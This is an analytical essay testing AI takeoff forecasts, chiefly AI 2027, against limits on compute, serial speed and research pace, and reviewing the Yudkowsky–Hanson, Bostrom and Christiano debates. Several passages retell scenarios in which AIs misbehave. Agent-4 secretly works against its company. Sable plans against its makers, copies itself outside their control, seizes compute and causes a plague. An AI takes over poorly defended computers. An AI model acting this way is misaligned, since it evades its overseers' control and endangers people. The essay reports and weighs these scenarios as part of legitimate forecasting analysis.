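# Could an AI system think far faster after absorbing its rivals? Takeoff scenarios tested against hardware and algorithmic limits

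## What thinking speed means and how the argument runs

Some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a single system, or the company that runs it, taking over its rivals' computers and models and soon doing years' worth of thinking each week. These forecasts are part of a wider debate about AI takeoff, the passage from systems about as capable as a person to systems far more capable than any group of people. AI 2027, a well-known scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives figures for thinking speed. By September 2027 in the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its best model, each at about 50 times human thinking speed, and inside that workforce "a year passes every week". For a later model, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose a speed of 200 times, which amounts to a century of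 thought in six months, or nearly four years a week. The scenario has two endings, and in both the leading project, or its AI, merges in some form with former rivals.

Figures like these mix several quantities: how fast one copy thinks, how many copies there are, how much total thinking they do, and how much faster research moves as a result. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how a language model works.

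### One token at a time

A language model is a large artificial neural network, a calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and produces a guess at the next token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The software adds the token to the text and runs the calculation again. A model that "reasons" before it answers works the same way, but it first writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, and builds its answer on that. For such systems, thinking speed has a fairly plain meaning, the number of tokens per second the model produces in one unbroken sequence of text.

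That line of thought is hard to split up, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates the speed limit for an older chip, the Nvidia A100. A model with around 100 layers needs about 200 large matrix multiplications in a row for each token. If each takes about 100 microseconds, a token takes 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens a second, even though the chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. Newer hardware raises the limit, but each token still has to wait for the earlier ones. The chip can work on many other requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so the limit applies to one line of thought and not to total output.

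An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications in parallel. The supply of computing power, called "compute", is usually measured in Nvidia H100s, each of which performs about 10^15 operations a second. A data centre houses thousands of AI chips, with the cabling, electricity and cooling they need to work together.

Companies use these chips to train models and to run them. In a training run, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its guesses. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the scenario, considers a 2024 OpenAI training run that would have used 100,000 H100s for four months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, produces tokens without changing the parameters.

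Training a model and running it use hardware very differently. Training text already exists, so the chips can process every position in a sentence at once, predicting the third word from the first two while also predicting the fourth from the first three. A running model must produce the third word before it can predict the fourth. More chips therefore speed up training fairly directly, but speed up a single line of thought much less.

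Training a model leaves its owner with enough hardware to run many copies of it. Jacob Steinhardt, in *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), calculates that the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would be enough to run it for about 3,400 years of work at human speed, or to run 3,400 copies for a year. He forecasts 1.8 million years for a typical large model in 2030, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

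### Speed, copies, throughput and research pace

Serial speed is the rate at which one copy of a model produces tokens. Multiplying it by the number of copies running at the same time gives throughput, the total amount of thinking per second. The research pace multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it.

In the story, OpenBrain's workforce in September 2027 consists of 300,000 copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Together they amount to 15 million human-equivalents. How much they speed up research is a separate multiplier, which can't be calculated from speed and number of copies alone. Here that multiplier is also 50, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

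An earlier month in the same story shows that throughput and the speed of algorithmic progress are separate measures. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, or 6 million human-equivalents, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would have without AI. Between March and September, throughput in human terms rises by a factor of 2.5, while the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises by a factor of more than 12. Most of the difference comes from quality. The March model is a superb coder with mediocre research judgement, while the September model is a better researcher than any human. The human-equivalent figure also counts each copy as one worker, but Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes about four copies working together to do the job of one top coder, so the 200,000 copies in March amount to 50,000 coders.

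In AI 2027, a multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. This counts calendar time, including the wait for experiments to finish. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario; more compute accounts for the rest. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The multiplier also measures speed relative to human researchers. If the cost of training a given model halves every year under human researchers, a multiplier of 100 makes it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before diminishing returns and hard limits stop it.

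A huge increase in thinking can produce a much smaller increase in the speed of progress. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, imagines 100 million automated researchers with roughly a million times the research effort of a leading laboratory. He argues that they would make algorithmic progress ten times faster, and calls this estimate conservative.

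Raising serial speed also reduces the number of copies that the same chips can run. Dean considers a 10-trillion-parameter model running on 1,000 units of a chip that he expects in 2027. With one instance on each chip and 440 lines of thought sharing each instance, the hardware runs 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If each instance is instead spread over ten chips and shared by only ten lines, the same hardware runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but total throughput falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

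Under Steinhardt's gentler rule, k³ copies can be replaced by a single copy that runs k² times faster, which cuts total throughput by a factor of k. With k = 5, 125 copies at five times human speed become one copy at 125 times. Aschenbrenner applies the rule to his own estimated fleet of up to 200 million human-equivalents and gets about a million researchers at 100 times human speed. He seems to have read human-equivalents as copies. At his starting speed of five times human, 200 million human-equivalents are 40 million copies, which the rule converts to fewer than half a million at 100 times. The two terms are easy to confuse, and the slip does little harm to his argument.

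### Which human?

A claim like "fifty times human speed" depends on an estimate of human speed, and forecasters' estimates vary widely. AI 2027 assumes people think at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens a second. Steinhardt uses 380 words a minute. Aschenbrenner uses 100 tokens a minute, about an eighth of the AI 2027 rate, a rough figure that he invites readers to check against their internal monologue. Eric Jang's blog post *Ultra Instinct* (2025) cites a still lower estimate, that people consciously take in 10 bits a second, equivalent to one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024. That estimate measures perception rather than thought, so it serves only to mark the bottom of the range.

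| Source | Human baseline | In tokens per second | A model at 100 tokens per second is | "50 times human" requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 10 words a second | 13.3 | 7.5 times human | 667 tokens per second |
| Steinhardt | 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 12 times human | 421 tokens per second |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 60 times human | 83 tokens per second |
| *Ultra Instinct* | 10 bits a second | 1 | 100 times human | 50 tokens per second |

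A copy that produces 667 tokens a second runs at 50 times human speed by the scenario's yardstick and at 400 times by Aschenbrenner's. The same copy therefore does either one year or eight years of human thinking per week, depending on the yardstick. The choice also changes how many people a fleet of copies is equivalent to. Aschenbrenner multiplies tens of millions of chips by the tokens that a dollar of computing buys and gets about a trillion tokens an hour. He divides this by the 6,000 tokens he assumes a human thinks in an hour to get 167 million people, which he rounds to 200 million. At the scenario's human speed of 10 words a second, the same fleet is equivalent to 21 million people.

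The comparison itself is open to doubt. Erdil starts from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, while a large model of the time needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. A computer with the brain's capacity could in principle have run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. By this estimate, a token takes very little computation compared with a moment of human thought, and Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He would rather compare total operations, or throughput.

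He is right that a high token rate proves nothing by itself. But throughput doesn't measure how soon a task gets done when each stage depends on the one before, which matters for the forecasts. A million slow copies do not finish such a task a million times sooner. Steinhardt suggests thinking of a "sped-up worker" instead of a "sped-up human", meaning one that is very quick at what it can do but has odd gaps in its abilities. That seems the sensible way to read any multiple of human speed. Tokens per second is the safer unit because anyone can measure it, though it doesn't show how much thinking each token represents.

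### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case for a merged system that thinks its way to a sudden lead comes down to a chain.

1. *Absorbing rivals adds compute.* In AI 2027, American officials draw up a plan to seize the trailing companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would lift it from 20% of the world's AI compute to 50%. That is a factor of 2.5. Dean projects that the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year anyway, so the seizure would be worth about nine months of ordinary growth.

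2. *Compute becomes serial speed or copies.* Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind, describe extra compute as speeding up thought either in depth, through faster sequential calculation, or in breadth, through more calculation in parallel. With 2.5 times the chips, an owner could run 2.5 times as many copies at the old speed. By Steinhardt's rule, the owner could instead keep the number of copies and run each about 1.8 times faster. Going beyond that means giving up copies, until hardware limits on speed end the trade.

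3. *Speed or copies become research progress.* AI researchers learn largely from experiments, which need chips of their own. Dean keeps the share of compute that runs AI researchers at 6% throughout 2027, because more of them would lack chips for their experiments, and he has the share for experiments climb from 4% in 2024 to 35%. Aschenbrenner calls limited compute the most important bottleneck. His reply is that automated researchers would waste far less of it, since they could spend the equivalent of months checking each experiment before starting it.

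4. *Progress raises speed again.* Better algorithms need less calculation per token. In Dean's projection the leading model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while growing more capable. Partly for that reason, and partly because the company has more chips, the number of copies doubles and their speed nearly does. Those copies then do more research. Genewein and colleagues note that such a loop could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. They add that frictions usually bend such curves into an S-shape, and that nobody yet knows where the frictions begin for AI research.

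The merger contributes only a modest factor at the first step of this argument. A speed-up of hundreds or thousands of times has to come from running fewer copies of the system so that each thinks faster, or from a feedback loop in which faster thinking speeds up the research that makes thinking faster.

### Takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly all this would happen. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the classic definition as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, but complains that both terms are vague. Genewein and colleagues define them somewhat more precisely. Their AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, perhaps in a tenth of the time.

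Cotra prefers a measure based on progress in the physical world, namely how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would bring if AI took over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI speeds up AI research until vastly superhuman systems exist within months, and these produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also depends on factories and chip plants, so it takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think research will only go modestly faster or avoid stagnating.

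The textbook chapter *Takeoff* separates a takeoff's speed from its polarity, which is whether one system or organisation pulls far ahead (unipolar) or several advance together (multipolar). A merger of all the leading projects would make a takeoff unipolar almost by definition. It would make the takeoff fast only if the four steps hold and the quantities in them are large enough. The cases that follow test both conditions.

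## The original argument that one system would outgrow and absorb the rest

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, described the feedback loop in the fourth step in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the key passage. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He gave no timetable in that passage, and his reasoning doesn't require the machine to acquire anyone else's computers.

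Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a timetable in 1996, when he was 17. His essay "Staring into the Singularity", whose opening lines Laurel Papworth reposted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Each doubling takes researchers two years of work, so he reasoned that if the researchers were computer programs, speed would double every two subjective years, meaning two years as the programs experience them.

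Once AIs match human researchers, then, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After n doublings the AIs run 2^n times as fast, and 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed. Nearly all of the speed-up comes at the end. The AIs reach 16 times human speed after three years and nine months, pass 1,000 times about a day and a half before the four years are up, and pass a million times about two minutes before. *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a mailing-list message from 1996, starts the same series with an eighteen-month doubling, so the total is three years. It puts the brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12. By its estimate, closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and the series then ends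 three years later, in roughly 2025.

The finite end date requires every part of making a faster computer, including the factory work, to speed up along with the thinking. Suppose instead that six months of the original two years go on manufacturing and installing chips, and that this part never gets faster. The cycles then last 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, shrinking towards six months but never below it. After four years the AIs think four times as fast as people, rather than infinitely fast as in the original series, and after ten years about 16,000 times as fast. This is ordinary exponential growth, with no end date.

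### Early objections

Yudkowsky's series met resistance almost at once on a futurist mailing list. He presented it in *Re: extropians-digest* (1996) as an answer to the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Hanson (1996) replied in the same thread that computer power is not smartness, and that the move to "subjective" years still needed an argument. Another reader, William Kitchen (1996), pointed out that computers already helped to design computers, through circuit simulators, layout tools and compilers, so the historical two-year doubling already included some feedback. He expected intelligent machines to shorten the doubling time, perhaps to a new constant value. Eugene Leitl (1996) doubted the premise itself, because memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its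 memory, was hardly rising.

Two years later, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that he saw no sign that hardware had improved in proportion to the number of people working on it. He doubted that doubling the workforce would halve the time to the next generation of chips, and asked whether anyone had figures. His evidence is about the number of researchers, while the series is about their speed. Twice as many engineers can end up waiting for one another, but engineers who think twice as fast finish every stage of thinking in half the time. The historical record therefore bears less directly on the series than it first appears to, although a factory would run no faster in either case.

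Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, answered the same day and largely stopped defending the arithmetic. He wrote that the series illustrated positive feedback but, as an actual scenario, "does not describe a plausible situation". He kept the conclusion because he thought nanotechnology, quantum computing and better thinking would all make the real event faster. He estimated that with computing power equal to one brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an AI of greater-than-human scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would come between an hour and a year later. With less computing power, it might take ten years, running on a substantial fraction of the internet of the day.

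In that last estimate, outside computers make up for poor hardware. *Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 message to the same list, gives a less optimistic view of what they could add. A crude first AI might use a tenth of the internet, lose some efficiency from being spread over badly connected machines, and still run "at glacial speeds".

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question over several weeks of blog posts, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local leap in one AI's ability. According to a definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around.

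His main reason was still the feedback loop. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares it to a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. An owner who spends the $500 has a steady extra income, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. Human researchers resemble the first owner, because they improve computers without improving their own brains, while an AI that rewrites itself resembles the second. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that such a loop should either fizzle out or explode, because a smooth rise on a human timescale would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A reader objected that this is a false choice, because the compound-interest equation, dy/dt = m × y, works for any growth rate m, and m can vary continuously from slow to fast. That seems right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's claim needs growth faster than compound interest,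 and he declined to put numbers on it.

His second reason directly concerns absorption. In his scenario, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then gains a huge amount of outside computing power by taking over badly protected machines or by legal means such as renting. He allowed that the AI might use this hardware poorly, so that 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster.

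On those figures the fifty years become five, which is still far longer than hours. The figures also imply that the pace of improvement rises with roughly the fourth root of computing power. If the same rule held for the seizure planned in AI 2027, which multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5, the company would improve its AI about 26% faster. Yudkowsky's figures were only illustrative, but he chose them to show that even an inefficient AI would gain a lot, and the gain is large only because he assumed such an enormous increase in computing power.

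He replied that every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times the hardware, so each would lead to more improvements than before. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium in which each splitting atom sets off, on average, slightly less than one other, until someone adds more uranium and the reaction takes off. Elsewhere in the debate he noted that neutron output can double in a tenth of a second even if each generation is only 1.0006 times as large as the last. That doubling takes about 1,155 generations. A research loop with the same 0.06% growth per cycle and a one-month cycle would need 96 years to double. Even past the threshold, a sudden takeoff therefore requires much higher growth per cycle or very short cycles.

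Yudkowsky also expected a jump in serial speed. Processors of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of 20 million. He therefore suspected that a well-designed AI on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. But later language models use many cycles for each token. Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second on an A100 is about four times human speed by AI 2027's yardstick, or 30 times by Aschenbrenner's. Language models can therefore be faster than people, but their advantage is smaller than the clock rates suggest by a factor of several hundred thousand or more.

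Yudkowsky thought a single project would keep these gains to itself because AIs with different designs could hardly trade what they had learned. Two AIs that each see an apple form their own internal concepts of it, and their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language". An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can trade the change to an AI built on different code. The same argument implies that absorbing rivals with different designs would give an AI their chips but little of their thinking.

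### Hanson's reply

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that improve its own tools, keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up the work of improving computers and led a skilled team that tried to do this. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

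Hanson's other main point was that technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on standards, after which groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. He accepted that some conditions favour a single winner, such as a resource worth much more than the effort of seizing and defending it, since whoever takes it first gains a further advantage. Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that one AI could take over the internet's poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs. Though they agreed on this mechanism, they disagreed about whether a small project could ever use it.

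Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, and Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson described the local explosion as a small team's AI becoming better than the rest of the world at some mix of innovating and stealing resources. He thought it resembled the plot of a "super-villain comic book" and gave 15 arguments against it, including that AI architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research and that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress. He also disputed Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, the leap from chimpanzees to humans, arguing that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which can take off past a threshold without much difference between the brains.

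Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described the AI of the 2020s very well. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he defended Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Large language models are much closer to the approach he dismissed. But their raw data is an enormous body of human writing, which fits his claim that an AI would need to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky was right that one general system would take on many different jobs, where Hanson had expected specialists to trade with one another. But Yudkowsky has since written that he was surprised by how little architectural complexity these systems needed and how far they improved just from more computing power.

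The evidence so far favours Hanson on the main question, whether one project leaves the others behind. Several large companies build on similar designs, ideas leak between them, and none has visibly left the rest behind. The question isn't settled, though, because Yudkowsky expected the real leap to begin only when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and AI had barely begun to improve itself in that way when most of this evidence was produced. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the disagreement as a question about returns, meaning how much further an AI improves by putting its gains back into its own thinking. Modern models of this feedback loop start from that question.

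### Bostrom's terms

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument much of its present vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished three kinds of superhuman mind. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that achieve far more together. A quality superintelligence is better at thinking. The first two roughly correspond to serial speed and number of copies. To illustrate speed superintelligence, Bostrom imagined a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times biological speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

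Bostrom also described limits on such a fast mind. At 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor. Physical experiments would seem so slow that the mind would prefer to work with digital objects. At a million times human speed, a signal to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as a jet flight does to a human passenger. Bostrom concluded that very fast minds that need to communicate often might move into the same building. That would be difficult for a system that grows by absorbing rivals, because their data centres stay where they were built. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) had already raised part of this problem by treating pooled internet computers as suited to tasks that split up easily.

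Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff rests partly on *hardware overhang*. If the software for human-level AI arrives late, the world may already have enough computers to run vast numbers of copies, or to run some copies very fast. The later the software arrives, the bigger the jump would be. An overhang of this kind now looks unlikely because AI companies train their models on about as many chips as they can get, leaving no large stock idle. A smaller overhang remains because the chips used to train a model can then run a great many copies of it, as Steinhardt calculated.

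The amount of compute a project could gain by absorbing others is also limited because AI chips are already in use. A company with 20% of the world's AI compute, like OpenBrain before the planned seizure, could increase its supply at most fivefold, even if it took all the rest. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, the increase was 10,000-fold because most of the world's computers were doing something else and the AI started on a thousand processors, fewer than a leading project would start with today.

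The last two terms concern what a leader can do with its lead. A leader has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its advantage is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in Bostrom's definition, quoted in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be an AI or a world government and need not arise through conquest. Bostrom linked both to the speed of takeoff. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, the others have time to catch up. A leader could gain compute from others in time to help it win, or only after it has won. The fast-takeoff argument depends on the first case, since compute gained after the race can't explain how the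 leader won it.

### Gradual takeoff and Sable

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that because many people are trying to build useful AI, someone will have a system that is nearly as good at research before anyone has one that is superb. The earlier system will already have sped up research and made money, so the world will have begun to change by the time the superb one arrives. He also rejected the chimpanzee precedent, arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so the sudden human leap is little evidence of how an industry that works towards its goal at every step will progress.

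In a definition that Davidson reproduces, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would involve growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of around 3%. Davidson's historical figures show why a gradual path is a reasonable default. Each of the five doublings of world output since 1913 took at least half as long as the one before, though the invention of farming may have brought a sharper break. Davidson guesses that growth with AI will be less smooth than Christiano expects, with one or two doublings arriving three or four times faster than the previous one, and a better than 20% chance of a jump of more than eightfold.

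Davidson also describes a weakness in the test. Economic output can lag well behind AI capabilities. Regulation or caution might keep advanced systems out of the economy until one of them takes control by force, in which case the takeoff would not appear in the growth figures.

Christiano's argument implies that a sudden gain of compute would play only a small role. If AI is already valuable before the decisive system appears, companies will have bought the useful chips and put them to work, and rivals will have nearly equal models to protect them. A merger could still create a dominant project, but it would be a large step in a contest between near-equals, without the 10,000-fold gain.

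Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave the older view a modern form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its central story, a fictional company called Galvanic builds a model named Sable, which does much of its reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read. One night the company lets Sable work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours on 200,000 chips, and during the run it starts to plan against its makers. It later gets copies of itself running outside the company and acquires money and more computing power. Sable then causes a plague, and people give it still more in the hope of finding treatments.

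Sable does not need a rival's chips for its first big step. Galvanic supplies all 200,000 chips for that night, only twice the number in the 2024 training run that Dean considered. The compute that Sable gains later helps it survive and spread, and some of it comes from people who think they are acting in their own interest. The story depends on two assumptions that Christiano would dispute: that a single night of extra thinking produces a large jump in ability, and that no other AI is close enough behind to notice or interfere.

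## AI 2027: rival laboratories and then rival AIs are merged

AI 2027 is the most fully quantified story of consolidation, with figures for compute, copies, thinking speed and research pace at most stages. It contains three mergers: Chinese laboratories combine in 2026, American laboratories combine in late 2027 in one of the two endings, and a single successor eventually replaces the leading American and Chinese AIs in both endings. The story also gives speeds for months without a merger, so readers can check how much of the acceleration comes from the mergers.

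Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant AI 2027 as a loose forecast. They have since stressed that 2027 was only their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. They also thought the takeoff, which happens during 2027 in the story, could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

### The story up to October 2027

OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is short of chips. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it older hardware. The Chinese government responds with the first merger, in which Chinese AI companies begin by sharing ideas. By the end of the year they share whole models and divide up the work, so that one campus might train a new model while another produces training data and a third runs experiments. In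 February 2027 Chinese spies also steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time.

By August DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute, but it still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace. Centralising the laboratories has helped China use its chips better without increasing their number. AI 2027 attributes the gap mainly to the shortage of chips, since China has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain alone has 20%.

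In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and in October a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the model. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The table lists the figures in order, with a dash where the story gives none.

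| Date | Ending | Model | Copies | Thinking speed (times human) | Research pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | both | Agent-1 | – | – | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | both | Agent-2 | – | – | 3 |
| March 2027 | both | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 | 4 |
| June 2027 | both | Agent-3 | 250,000 | – | 10 |
| August 2027 | both | – | – | – | 25 |
| September 2027 | both | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 | 50 |
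| October 2027 | race | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 60 | – |
| November 2027 | race | Agent-5 | 400,000 | – | – |
| First half of 2028 | race | Agent-5 | – | 200 | – |
| Late 2027 | slowdown | Safer-1 | – | – | 20 |
| February 2028 | slowdown, after the merger | Safer-3 | 400,000 | 75 | 200 |
| April 2028 | slowdown, after the merger | Safer-4 | almost 1 million | 40 | – |

AI 2027 uses the number 200 for two different quantities. In the race ending, each copy of Agent-5 thinks at 200 times human speed, which produces the century of thought in six months. In the slowdown ending, 200 is the research pace multiplier, and each copy thinks at 75 times human speed.

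The race ending's speed figure of 200 is also a supposition. It equals about 2,700 tokens a second by the scenario's conversion, and AI 2027's note on it doesn't derive it from any hardware. Dean's forecast partly supports it, since he expects companies to shift some of their chips from running more copies to running copies faster in 2028, when further copies add less and hardware invented in late 2027 comes into wide use.

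In the race ending, the American companies do not merge. Seizing the trailing companies' data centres remains a contingency plan, and thinking speed still rises from 30 to 200 times human in little more than a year. In the slowdown ending the companies do merge, and each copy then thinks at 75 and later 40 times human speed. The unmerged company therefore ends up with much faster AIs. This is partly because the merged project runs more copies at lower speed by April 2028, but even its fastest stated speed is well under half that of Agent-5, the unmerged company's AI.

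### Where the speed comes from

Two advances in method drive the jump in March 2027, and both extend real research. AI 2027 calls the first "neuralese". A language model that reasons in text has to write each conclusion as tokens before its early layers can use it, and each token carries only about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead feeds the thousands of numbers that represent a thought inside the model straight back to its early layers. This could carry over 1,000 times more information from one step to the next, which lets each step hold more thought but doesn't make the steps faster.

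Neuralese makes training less efficient because the chips can no longer process a whole sentence at once. Each step needs the internal state from the previous step, so the chips must work through the sentence in order. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed that this was why the leading companies had not adopted the method by 2025, and they expected better techniques to make it worthwhile by April 2027.

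The other advance is iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies and keeps the best answers, which takes a lot of computing power but gives better results. It then trains a new model to reach those results quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo learned in roughly this way. The method suits mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 models can also judge work with no clear right answer. If they can't, this part of the acceleration would largely be limited to mathematics and programming.

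Hardware contributes as well. Dean expects the leading company to have its own chip for running models in 2027. The chip he sketches does as many calculations as 100 H100s but reads its memory as fast as 200 of them, and he treats memory bandwidth as the best measure of how well a chip runs a model. The company also keeps buying chips, increasing its total from the equivalent of 7 million H100s in the first quarter of 2027 to 15 million in the last. The part that runs AI researchers grows from 400,000 to 1 million, a factor of 2.5, which is as much as the merger would bring.

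Dean's forecast gives inconsistent figures for how many copies of the AI run in 2027 and how fast they think. Its summary has about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of the year, its table has 600,000 at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter, and its text has an average of around 300,000 at 20 times human speed through the year. At the scenario's human speed of 13.3 tokens a second, the summary's speed is 665 tokens a second and the text's is 266.

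| Figure | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, March 2027 | 200,000 | 400 | 80 million |
| Dean's table, first quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Story, September 2027 | 300,000 | 667 | 200 million |
| Dean's table, third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Dean's table, fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |
| Dean's summary, end of 2027 | 1 million | 667 | 667 million |
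| Dean's text, average for 2027 | 300,000 | 267 | 80 million |

The story and Dean's table roughly agree on total throughput, but the story has fewer copies that each think faster. The summary's total is 2.6 times the table's for the last quarter. Comparing the end of December with a three-month average could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The gap is about as large as the merger's whole effect on compute, so the thinking speeds in AI 2027 are too rough to show what a merger would change.

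### The American merger

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share and interrogates them separately. When they contradict one another, the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then trains a replacement, Safer-1, without neuralese, so that people can follow its reasoning in English. But Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, while DeepCent is catching up.

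In AI 2027, the president then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and has them sell OpenBrain most of their compute. The companies' leaders accept token payments and file no lawsuits, and in return they and many of their staff join the enlarged project. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but the other 20 points are in small clusters, serve critical purposes or would take too long to secure.

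In this story, the merger compensates for a safety measure. Giving up Agent-4 cuts OpenBrain's multiplier by a factor of 3.5, and the merger multiplies its chips by 2.5 to offset the delay. The race path shows that model quality matters much more than the number of chips. Dean puts the average multiplier in the last quarter of 2027 at 2,000 if OpenBrain keeps racing with its own chips. In February 2028, the merged project has 2.5 times as large a share of world compute but a tenth of that multiplier.

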